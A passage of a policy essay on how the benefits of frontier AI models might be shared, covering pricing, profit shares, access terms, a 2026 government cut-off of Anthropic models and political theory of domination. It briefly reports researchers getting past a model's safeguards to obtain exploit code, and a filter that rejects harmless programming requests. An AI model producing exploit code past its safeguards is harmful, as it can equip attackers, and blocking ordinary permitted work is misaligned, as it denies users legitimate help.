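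Current volumes give a rough idea of how large each person's share would be. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. If OpenAI had divided all of that API traffic equally among 8.2 billion people, leaving nothing for paying customers, each person would have had about 2,400 tokens a day, or about 1,800 words, counting both questions and answers. A tenth of the traffic would have given each person 180 words. ChatGPT's own traffic would add to the total, and capacity is growing, but most people would probably do best to sell their share or pool it with others.

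The value of a slice would also depend on how the scheme defined it. A fixed number of tokens loses value as tokens get cheaper, while a fixed percentage of the owner's capacity grows with the company. If holders could sell only to the owner, the owner would set the price. A slice of one company's model is still revocable access to a service, so computing time that could run any model would give its holder more independence.

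### Results that nobody can take back

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding this shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predictions in 2021, and a year later it held more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. The licence allows commercial use and is irrevocable. A biologist who studies a neglected parasite can look up its proteins without owning an AI chip or asking DeepMind for anything.

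Some of the benefit of AlphaFold 2 came from sharing the capability itself. DeepMind had published the model's code and weights as well as the AlphaFold database, so scientists whose protein was missing from the database, or who had designed a new one, could run the model themselves. The database therefore doesn't prove that sharing results is enough, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

DeepMind was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules. When it announced the model in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website, for non-commercial research, with a small daily allowance and a limited choice of molecules. Meanwhile, its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to design drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had published the paper without the code. That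 November, DeepMind released the code and began giving the weights to academics on request. The terms at the time banned commercial use and the training of similar models on the predictions. A university in Nairobi could use AlphaFold 3 to study a malaria protein, but a company next door couldn't use it to develop a medicine for sale. DeepMind has changed the conditions before, so a laboratory should read the current licence before building a project on the model.

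Those restrictions mattered less once other groups rebuilt the method from the published description. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar model open to commercial use, in the same month. Outsiders have no such description of the model behind Anthropic's recent discoveries.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an unreleased Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data even from quantum computers. Three support the security of some of these systems and one describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Two days later the company posted a five-page proof, also found by an internal model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, a generalization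 of a matrix to infinite dimensions, maps some smaller, closed part of the space into itself. The proof constructs one that doesn't, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

Outsiders can check the proofs in these papers by computer, teach them and extend them, and Anthropic can't take the knowledge back. Cryptographers also learned of the attack in time to respond. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the US standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

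The next question is how much the attack can be improved, and Anthropic decides whether to use the model that found it to answer that. Other researchers have to rely on their own reasoning and weaker models. They can't repeat the search to see how many attempts failed or whether the model found anything that Anthropic left out, and they can't retrain the model to specialise in areas such as the systems that banks use. A ministry of health that would rather have the model used for tuberculosis research in December can't arrange this itself and has to ask Anthropic.

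An owner could give outsiders some of that choice without releasing the weights. Observatories let astronomers apply for telescope time, and committees of scientists rank the applications. Similarly, an AI company could reserve a tenth of an unreleased model's running time for questions that an outside panel chooses, run the searches on its own computers, and publish the failures as well as the successes. It could still screen out dangerous requests. An agreement would need to fix the number of hours and state who appoints the panel, since a company that appointed the panel itself would largely control which questions were chosen.

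### Terms to check before accepting a service

A promise of "access to advanced AI" leaves nearly everything to the provider. A recipient should settle at least these terms:

| Term | What to settle in writing |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model, with which safeguards, and how soon the recipient gets its successors |
| Usage limits | How much use the offer includes, what happens at the limit, and whether the owner may lower it |
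| Competing models | Whether the recipient may train its own models on the answers |
| Data | What the owner stores, for how long, in which country, and who may read it |
| Withdrawal | How much notice the owner must give, and how long the old version stays available |
| Outside orders | Which governments and suppliers can stop the service, and what the owner must then do |

A recipient can't tell from a model's name alone which version it will get. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5, has safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones, and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A utility promised "Anthropic's newest model" to defend its network could therefore get answers from the older one.

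Anthropic also required that customer data from Fable be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This serves a safety purpose, but a hospital whose national law forbids storing patient records abroad would have to keep those records out of the model or do without it.

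OpenAI and Anthropic each forbid customers, in their standard terms, to train rival models on its models' answers. This protects the companies from distillation, but it also prevents a country from using a subsidised service to help build its own model. A government with some bargaining power could ask for an exception for, say, a public model in a language that the company serves badly.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

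Events in June 2026 tested the last two terms in the table. Anthropic released both models on June 9, but limited Mythos to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and computing suppliers, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

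The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a statement by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, that the administration asked the company to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, and its tests later showed that several less capable models could find the same ones.

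At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company immediately needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreign persons in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had been running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. In the log he published, the model answers at 9:57 p.m. and is unavailable at 9:59, less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026).

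People who opened a new chat that evening got another Claude model. Chats already under way in Fable and requests from customers' software ended with an error, according to 9to5Mac. The interruption was worst for businesses that had built Fable into their own products, because they had to change their software on a Friday night.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, which was 18 days after the models disappeared according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Foreign partners in Glasswing had to wait while Anthropic continued to discuss their access with the government.

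When customers got the service back, Anthropic had added a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

A foreign customer could hardly have predicted the order from the law. American export controls on AI had mostly concerned chips. Model weights would have been the natural next target, as Rozenshtein explains, but a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. Commerce instead treated remote use of the model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory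 opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department doesn't publish letters of this kind, so other customers had to rely on Anthropic's account and press reports to learn what the order prohibited.

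Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process, but no such process followed. OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request, received clearance for a broad launch only in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, even though a June 2 executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) asked in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

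Until someone answers that question, an American company may be unable to keep a promise to give a foreign ministry access. The ministry could ask for written assurance from the US government before it signs, and pay monthly rather than years in advance. Compensation for a cut-off would help cover the ministry's costs, but supply contracts commonly excuse a company from paying it if the company's government ordered the cut-off.

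### What a cut-off costs when there are alternatives

Customers lose less from a cut-off if they can switch to another model. Suppose Fable saves a firm $10,000 a day and the next-best model saves it $9,000. An 18-day cut-off then costs the firm $18,000 plus the work of switching. If no other model could do the job, it would cost $180,000. In June, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout the cut-off, so most customers had a good alternative the same evening.

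Downloaded open-weight models offer a more secure fallback, and they are now close behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

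Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) translates such a lag into work. In September it put open models about 4.4 months behind by the length of the tasks they could complete. The length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could manage tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

times as long. For jobs that would take a person less than eight hours, Mozilla found that either kind of model would do. A company that uses AI to answer customers' emails could therefore fall back on an open model with little loss, while one that hands over twelve-hour programming projects would notice the difference. The open model may also be cheaper. Mozilla lists one that scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price.

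This reply is strong for everyday uses in today's market, but it has gaps. Competition between American companies doesn't protect customers from the American government, and in the last days of June neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 was open to the general public. A state that won't run Chinese models in its ministries has to accept roughly twice the lag. Raschka compares open models with closed ones that are on the market, which leaves out the unreleased model behind Anthropic's cryptography papers, so the public may be more than 93 days behind the owners.

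The fallback also has to be ready before it is needed. A ministry would want the weights on its own machines, a chip supplier that the same government can't cut off, and staff who regularly test that its software works with the other model. OpenAI's paper for the G20 supports part of this, recommending that customers be able to move their data and agents' workflows between providers. Downloaded models also become outdated, and the lag stays short only while someone keeps publishing new ones. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer but decided against it.

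Many governments want more than a fallback. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, calling the June cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own. Few of these projects are likely to match the frontier, but a year-old model under national control may be enough to keep a tax office or a hospital running until the better service comes back.

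## Checking prices, competition and private use of the model

Customers who can switch to another model have some protection against high prices and sudden cut-offs. A true monopolist's customers couldn't switch, so the sharing arrangement would have to protect them. Sharing the profits with the public doesn't lower the price, and it can give people a reason to want the monopoly to continue.

### Why a profit share leaves the price unchanged

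Suppose that only one company sells accounts for a certain AI service. To sell Q accounts, it has to set the yearly price P, in dollars, at

P = 100 − Q

Each account costs $20 a year to serve, so the company's profit is

(P − 20) × Q = (80 − Q) × Q

Profit is largest, at $1,600, when Q is 40 and the company charges $60. Another 40 people would pay more than the $20 it costs to serve them but less than $60, so they go without. They would have gained $20 each on average, or $800 in all, and nobody else receives that value. With straight-line demand like this, the lost surplus is always half the monopolist's profit, as the textbook chapter *Imperfect Competition* shows.

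Now a public fund takes a fraction s of the profit. The company keeps

(1 − s) × (80 − Q) × Q

The share reduces every possible profit by the same proportion, so selling 40 accounts is still the company's best choice. With a 50% share, the fund receives $800 and the company keeps $800, but the price is still $60 and the same 40 people go without. The French economist Augustin Cournot reached the same conclusion about a tax on a monopolist's net income in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). It also holds for the rising bands of a windfall clause, because a company that keeps part of every extra dollar still wants the largest profit it can get.

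A levy on each unit sold, by contrast, raises the cost of serving a customer. To collect the same $800, the fund would have to charge $40 per account.

| Arrangement | Price | Accounts sold | Company keeps | Fund receives | Users' gain | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | – | $800 | $800 |
| 50% of profit | $60 | 40 | $800 | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| $40 per account | $80 | 20 | $400 | $800 | $200 | $1,800 |
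| Price equal to cost | $20 | 80 | – | – | $3,200 | – |

Charging an AI monopolist a percentage of its revenue also raises the price customers pay, unless serving them costs nothing. So a government that wants money from the monopolist without making the service more expensive should take a share of profit rather than charge a fee per account or per token.

It also has to define profit carefully. Upton, in *Lectures in Microeconomics*, warns against taxing accounting profit, which is calculated without deducting the return that shareholders need on their money. Suppose that return makes up $10 of the $20 cost of each account, because shareholders paid for the data centres. If the fund takes half of the accounting profit, the company will behave as if each account cost $30 and raise its price to $65.

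The example also assumes that the model is already built. If training it costs $1,000 and the company expects to earn $1,600 from customers, the company will build it. A fund that takes half of the $1,600 leaves only $800, so the company won't build the model. A fund that lets the company recover its training costs first, and then takes half of the remaining $600, leaves it with a gain of $300. Cournot thought the most harmful effect of an excessive tax on profits was that it discouraged new investment.

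### When the public can vote on the price

Votes could change the result, depending on the public fund's goal. If the fund aims to pay the largest possible dividend, it will favor a price of $60, as private shareholders do. If it also cares about users, it will favor a lower price. *Imperfect Competition* gives the usual rule for a publicly owned firm, which is to choose the price that is best for society within the firm's budget. In the example, that price is $20 if the firm only has to break even, or about $35.50 if it must also recover $1,000 of training costs.

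At $20, users gain $3,200 and the fund gets no dividend. At the monopoly price with a 50% share, the public gets $1,600, half of it as users and half through the fund. If everyone uses the service, the public is therefore better off with a low price than with a dividend. A half-owner with enough votes might even push the price below cost, because private shareholders would bear half the loss. Those shareholders would have good reason to ask for a minimum price in the agreement.

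A national fund has less reason to cut prices for foreigners. For example, an American fund might own half the company when one user in five is American.

| Price | Dividend to the fund | Gain to American users | Total for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $800 | $160 | $960 |
| $50 | $750 | $250 | $1,000 |
| $20 | – | $640 | $640 |

The fund would vote for a price of $50. Users in Nairobi would pay somewhat less than under a purely private monopoly, but $30 more than the service costs to provide.

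Private owners can be customers too. *Taxation under Oligopoly in a General Equilibrium Setting* (2017) models companies that consider what their shareholders pay for the product, and finds counterintuitive results for profit taxes. A profit share might lower the price after all, because owners who keep less of the profit care more about what they pay as users. This would matter little for a chatbot with a billion users and a few thousand large investors.

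A government can influence the price without owning shares by choosing how to award an exclusive contract. Upton imagines a university that will let either Coke or Pepsi sell all the cola on campus. If the contract goes to the company that offers the university the most money, students pay the monopoly price. If it goes to the company that promises the lowest price, competition between the bidders pushes the price down to cost. Similarly, two equally good AI companies would pay up to $1,600 for the right to charge $60, or offer to charge about $20 if the lowest price won. But a supplier that makes almost nothing on each customer has little reason to serve them well, so the contract would also have to specify the model, its speed and its usage limits.

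### How recipients come to want the monopoly's profits

A fund that takes half of the monopolist's profit receives $800. Suppose a rival then develops an equally good service. In Cournot's model of competition, each company chooses how much to sell, given what the other sells. Each would sell about 27 accounts at a price of about $47 and make a profit of $711. Users' gain would rise from $800 to $1,422. But the fund would receive only $356 if it took half of the first company's profit alone, or $711 if it took half of both companies' profits. Officials who depended on the fund for part of their budget would lose money from a change that helped the public.

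The windfall function of O'Keefe and colleagues creates a similar conflict. A single firm that earned all of an industry's profits would owe more than several firms that split them, so a charity that depended on these payments would be better off with the single firm. The owner could still shut out rivals, as Anthropic did when it cut off Windsurf. If that raised the owner's profits, the recipients would get part of the increase.

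### The tobacco settlement of 1998

In November 1998, the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits that states had brought over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to make yearly payments indefinitely to the 46 states that signed. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, put the total at $206 billion over the first 25 years.

The payments depend on cigarette sales, so according to Viscusi and Hersch they are equivalent to a tax of about 33 cents a pack. The states get less if Americans buy fewer cigarettes, and they can also lose money when smokers switch to companies outside the agreement. The federal appeals court decision *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2d Cir. 2010) explains that the companies may cut their payment by three times the market share they lose to outsiders. With the 2009 base payment of $9 billion, each further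 percentage point lost would cost the states $270 million.

A state can avoid this cut by passing and enforcing a law that makes outside manufacturers either join the agreement or put money into an escrow account for every cigarette they sell. All the settling states passed such laws. Outsiders generally can't get the deposits back for 25 years, and even a new company that couldn't have caused the past harm has to pay. Viscusi and Hersch call this a "competitive shield" for the companies that settled. They point out that the major cigarette makers took part in the bargaining, but smokers and possible new competitors did not.

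The economist Jeremy Bulow has argued that the settlement preserved the companies' profits at smokers' expense. The companies raised prices by about $2 a carton more than taxes and settlement payments required, according to Snyder's (2007) summary of his argument. States that hadn't taken part in the negotiations had a week to decide whether to join. Smokers in a state that refused would have paid the higher prices anyway, but the state would have received nothing. A small country might face the same pressure if a dominant AI company offered a share of its profits to every government that accepted its terms.

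An earlier proposal, from 1997, would have been even more favourable to the companies and governments. Bulow and Klemperer's *The Tobacco Deal* estimates that it would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year, while the government would have received about $13 billion. Most of the difference would have come from smokers.

Some states borrowed against their future payments and spent the money at once, which left them more exposed if a company couldn't pay. In 2003, an Illinois court found that Philip Morris had deceived smokers about light cigarettes, and the company had to post a large bond to appeal. Anderson reports in *States Come to Rescue Philip Morris, Sort Of* that attorneys general from 37 states asked the court to set a bond that wouldn't harm their "vital interests". The states were expecting $2.5 billion from the company the following week. California Healthline's *States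 File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* notes that the states had also threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment, and that several large states, including California and New York, didn't sign the request.

The settlement didn't stop competition. Between 1997 and 2007, the original companies' market share fell from 97.1% to 85.9%, while outsiders' share rose from 0.4% to a peak of 8.1% before falling to 5.4%. Outsiders also paid slightly less per carton than the original companies. Two cigarette importers sued New York over its laws, and early in the case the Second Circuit asked whether the state was pursuing legitimate policy goals or improperly wanted to share in monopoly profits. New York won after a trial, and the court upheld that judgment in 2010.

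The case therefore shows that governments may pass laws to protect this kind of income, but not that they will succeed in protecting a monopoly. Tobacco also differs from AI because higher prices served the public by discouraging smoking. A government negotiating with an AI company can avoid the worst incentives by taking a share of profit rather than a fee per sale, and by refusing any term that cuts the payment when rivals gain customers. It should also refuse to promise laws that impose costs on those rivals, and avoid borrowing against payments it hasn't received.

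### One shareholder in every AI company

A fund that owned half of each company in the two-company example would receive $711 if the companies competed and $800 if they jointly behaved like a monopolist. The Sanders bill bans coordination, but managers who know that their largest shareholder also owns shares in their rivals might compete less aggressively without being told to.

Economists have tested this idea on American airlines, because large asset managers often hold shares in several of them. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014) found that ticket prices on a route tended to rise when the airlines flying it gained more owners in common. The result also held when they used only the ownership changes caused by a merger of two large asset managers, which makes it less likely that investors were buying into routes where they expected prices to rise.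 In 2021, Tecu called the finding potentially the first empirical evidence of harm from a very widespread pattern of ownership.

Other economists disputed it. The measure of common ownership combined the airlines' market shares with data on who owned and controlled them. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, argued that the link with prices came from the market shares, not ownership or control. They also found that the results changed with assumptions about who controls an airline during bankruptcy.

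Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry'* that the critics' test was meant to hold market shares constant but didn't. The test's variable fell as market shares rose, because the data didn't cover the same observations in every period. This dispute is a good reason not to predict AI prices from the airline figures. A public fund is still a concern, because it might have far more votes in each company than an asset manager has in an airline.

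A more recent study suggests that the effect depends on what else the shareholder owns. When one industry expands and lowers its prices, companies in other industries benefit. For AI the reason is easy to see, because banks and factories buy it. A shareholder who owns a bank as well as an AI company therefore has a reason to want cheap AI. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, express this in a formula, given here without a factor that is close to 1 when the economy has many industries:

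(price − cost) / price = (m + (1 − m) × a − b) / θ

Here m is a company's market share, a is the weight its managers give to the profits of direct rivals, and b is the weight they give to the profits of companies in other industries. The number θ measures how readily buyers switch from one industry's products to another's. With five equal companies and θ at 3, values that Azar and Vives use in their simulations, the effect of different owners might look like this:

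| Owners | a | b | Price of a service that costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different investors in each company | 0 | 0 | $107 |
| One large fund that holds only AI companies | 0.5 | 0 | $125 |
| One large fund that holds the whole economy | 0.5 | 0.5 | $103 |

The weights of 0.5 are only illustrative, but the airline data fit the general pattern. Azar and Vives found that greater common ownership within the industry was associated with higher fares, and greater common ownership across industries with lower ones. Ownership by the three largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, lowered fares overall.

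On price, the broad public fund that OpenAI proposed in April is a better design than a fund that holds only AI companies. But even a broad fund can depend heavily on AI. Zuckerman notes that seven large technology companies that have invested heavily in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A fund that copied the index would therefore have about a third of its money in them. It could limit their weight, but the public would then get less of the AI industry's gains.

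American Action Forum calls common ownership "generally illegal" under federal law. This overstates the law, since asset managers openly hold shares in competing airlines. The legal problem with the Sanders bill comes mainly from its board seats.

### The advantage that never appears as profit

A developer can use an unreleased model to write training code, test ideas and design the next model. No customer pays for this work, so the company's accounts show the cost of the computing but no income from it. Suppose a company makes $30 billion from its customers and spends $40 billion on running an unreleased model to do research. It reports a $10 billion loss and so owes nothing under a windfall clause, even though it may have gained a lead over every competitor.

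OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher would do this kind of work. Altman and Pachocki list it among the company's three main goals and believe that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. If they are right, research may become the most valuable use of a frontier model, and the public would have no share in it.

They also give a safety reason for using AI this way. Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is a hard research problem, and they expect to need AI systems that can find mistakes and explore alternatives alongside human researchers. A ban on private research use could therefore delay safety work as well as the next, more capable model.

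The size of the lead depends on how much the model speeds up research and how long rivals take to build something as good. If research goes g times as fast for k months before rivals catch up with the tool, the company gains

(g − 1) × k

months of ordinary research. A model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, and that rivals match after three months, adds a month and a half to the lead. If research goes four times as fast and rivals need a year, the company gains three years. Outsiders would need to know both numbers to judge whether private use mattered, and the company has the best information about the speed-up.

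Supporters of profit sharing can reply that the public will get its share when a valuable lead eventually produces profits. This is probably true if the company uses its lead to sell better products, but the public may have to wait a long time. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment of $100 billion in ten years is worth about $39 billion today. The company may also put each year's gains into more private research, or use its lead for political influence that never appears in its accounts. And if the lead eventually drives out competitors, some of the shared profit will come from users paying monopoly prices.

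Shares deal with the delay better than a windfall clause does, because their price can rise while the company is still losing money, but only if investors know about the lead. A public fund with a seat on the board might learn of it earlier, but probably couldn't tell anyone. With so few dividends, the fund would also have to sell shares to spend the gain, which would reduce its influence, as Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. A fund that began with 50% of a company and sold a twentieth of its remaining shares every year would have about 30% of the company left after ten years.

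If competition stays as close as it is now, private use of a model will bring only short leads. Open models are already close behind the best closed ones on the market, and several companies are competing at the frontier. But rivals can learn from a released model by studying its answers, which they can't do with a model that only its owner's staff can use. The more a private model speeds up research, the less reliably a short gap between public models indicates a short gap between companies.

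An agreement could require the company to report how much of its computing power goes to research by unreleased models, and could limit how long the company may use a model privately before giving outside researchers access. It would also need a safety exception, and someone other than the company would have to decide when that exception applied.

It could also charge the company for its own use of its models. If the company ran 10 trillion tokens a day through an unreleased model and a similar model sold for $5 per million tokens, the use would be worth about $18 billion a year. A 10% charge would bring in $1.8 billion, even if the company made no profit that year. However, the parties would have to agree on a price for a model that isn't for sale, and the charge would make safety research more expensive. Exempting safety research would avoid that added expense but give the company a reason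 to describe as much of its work as possible as safety research.

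## Checking whether recipients depend on the owner's goodwill

An owner who charges a fair price and pays every dividend on time may still have the power to stop doing either. An old tradition in political philosophy holds that the recipients aren't free even while the benefits keep arriving, though many people would see no problem with that arrangement. Several recent writers on AI argue that the benefits may become less secure as the technology improves.

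### Why a kind owner can still be a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit sets out the older argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003). Republicanism in this sense goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. It defines freedom as non-domination, or living without a master. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's life "more or less at will and with impunity", whether or not he ever does. Pettit's example is the American colonists, who paid little tax to London but objected that a parliament able to take one penny from them could also take their last, and that even a kindly master would dominate them.

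Suppose a hospital has used one company's model for ten years at a fair price, and the service has never failed. If the company is free to close the account tomorrow and the hospital can't work without it, the company dominates the hospital. This can harm the hospital even if the account stays open. Its managers might decline to give evidence to a competition inquiry, or might accept a new clause on patient data without complaint, because they don't want to annoy the company.

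Recipients can be protected without being self-sufficient. A household depends on its electricity company, but the company can't disconnect it on a whim where the law limits the reasons for doing so. A contract can protect the hospital similarly, by listing the only grounds for closing the account and making the company pay if it closes the account for any other reason. Having a good alternative, as most chatbot users do today, also reduces the company's power over its customers.

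Pettit applies the same test to governments. People need a state to protect them from private power, but the state can dominate them too unless elections, general laws, courts and a division of powers restrain it. These restraints mostly protect a state's own citizens. A foreign ministry that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 was in much the same position as the colonists, since it had no vote in the government that gave the order.

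### Rawls on who owns the productive assets

The political philosopher John Rawls made a related objection to the modern welfare state. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning apply it to AI in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. Huang is a researcher at Anthropic, and Manning also worked on the benefit-sharing study by Dennis and colleagues.

In what Rawls called welfare-state capitalism, a few people own most of the productive assets, and the state taxes them to guarantee everyone else a minimum income. Rawls objected that the owners have influence over politics and everyone else depends on payments, which would still be true if the minimum were higher. He preferred a property-owning democracy, an idea he took from the economist James Meade, in which many people own capital and have valuable skills from the start. Inheritance rules, progressive taxes and good schools would keep ownership widely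 spread, so that citizens could "manage their own affairs".

A payment of $12,000 a year provides the same income as $240,000 in assets yielding 5%. But a legislature can end the payment with one vote, while the holder of the assets can sell them, borrow against them or leave them to a child. The holder still relies on the law to protect the assets, but the same law also protects people with far more political influence.

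Sanders's proposed fund falls between Rawls's two systems. Its $7 trillion would come to about $20,500 for each person in America, but nobody could sell or vote their own part, and the cheques would depend on Congress. Rawls might not have objected to public ownership itself, because he thought liberal socialism could also be just. Giving people the shares outright would make them more independent of Washington, but those short of cash would sell first, mostly to the rich. A law could slow this by letting people vote their shares immediately but sell them only after some years.

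### Predistribution and the windfall clause

Huang and Manning call their practical version of Rawls's idea predistribution. *The Predistribution Solution* (Vogel and Malhotra, 2025) defines predistribution as policy that seeks more equal opportunities, resources and power, whereas redistribution takes from some people and gives to others. The distinction isn't sharp, and *Power, Predistribution, and Social Justice* (2019) describes predistribution as poorly understood. Timing matters most to Huang and Manning, who want people to have skills, tools and capital before AI makes a few owners extremely rich.

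*Predistribution over Redistribution*, an earlier post from the Collective Intelligence Project, tests the windfall clause against this idea. Its main complaint is that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become concentrated. By then, the company that owes the money might be powerful enough to overturn, evade or ignore its promise. Even if the company pays, most people would receive money from an economy in which they have no part.

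The post wrongly says that a company whose profits equal 10% of world output would donate less than 2% of those profits. The donation would be 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of the profits. The clause is therefore more generous than the post suggests, but the company would still keep about 82% of its profits and all its control over the model.

Huang and Manning's complaint about timing is only partly fair. Nvidia already earns enough to owe a first payment, and nobody thinks the law couldn't be enforced against it. But the first payments are small, and the 20% band begins at nearly five times Nvidia's current yearly profit, so they are right about the payments that would matter most.

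They also expect that governments would split up, regulate or nationalise such a company before it owed much. Their example is the Bell telephone system, which the United States broke up after its revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world output. This expectation is in tension with their main complaint, since a government that can break up a company can probably also make it pay. The complaint holds only if AI gives its owner a kind of power that Bell never had.

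Some of Huang and Manning's alternatives would give recipients things they could keep, such as training, electricity supplies, local computing centres, or shares in driverless-truck companies for the drivers who lose their jobs. Others, such as lower prices in poorer regions, would leave the owner as free as before to withdraw the service. A policy can therefore be predistributive and still fail Pettit's test. Huang and Manning also suggest that a trucking company might give up shares in return for approval of its driverless fleet. That would be a bad bargain if it let the company avoid a safety review. It would be safer to offer the company tax credits or cheap loans for the shares, which they also mention.

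Their point about timing applies to cash as well. They accept that a basic income could be predistributive if it began early enough for people to invest it in tools and skills. A basic income introduced after employment collapsed would go to people with little power to insist on its size or continuation.

### When rulers no longer need people's work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain why that bargaining power might disappear. In their account, governments look after people because productive people pay more tax and because neglected people can threaten a government's hold on power through elections or revolt. Suppose a state spends $150,000 on a child's education, and the adult then pays an extra $10,000 a year in tax for 40 years, or $400,000 in total. If AI does the adult's job instead, the state gets nothing back for the $150,000 it spent.

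A government in that position would resemble a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people. Many such states neglect their citizens, but the outcomes vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

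Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI. Automated surveillance could detect a revolt early, and cheap armed drones could defeat it. A ruler who gave in once could also take the benefits back when the danger had passed.

They are more hopeful about democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Research they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that already had fairly strong democracies did not. This is a good reason to set up the rules for sharing AI wealth before it arrives.

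One proposed check is to watch where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A steep rise in the share from AI companies would be a warning, though Norway shows that a government can rely heavily on one industry and still serve its people.

The argument is weakest where people can vote. Retired people do little taxable work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on pensions, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. Drago and Laine could reply that today's workers pay for those pensions and expect to receive their own, and that votes protect people only while those in power respect the result. They also argue that a country which taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind rivals that didn't. The argument also assumes that AI will replace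 nearly all human work, but if people keep even half of it, governments will still need them.

Their remedy is to spread the technology widely, which conflicts with the safety case for closed models. They think locking AI inside a few laboratories is the most likely way to bring the curse about. They would reduce the risk of misuse by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software. A profit share could pay for these defences, which might shorten the time a dangerous model has to stay closed.

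### Exclusive access as a route to seizing power

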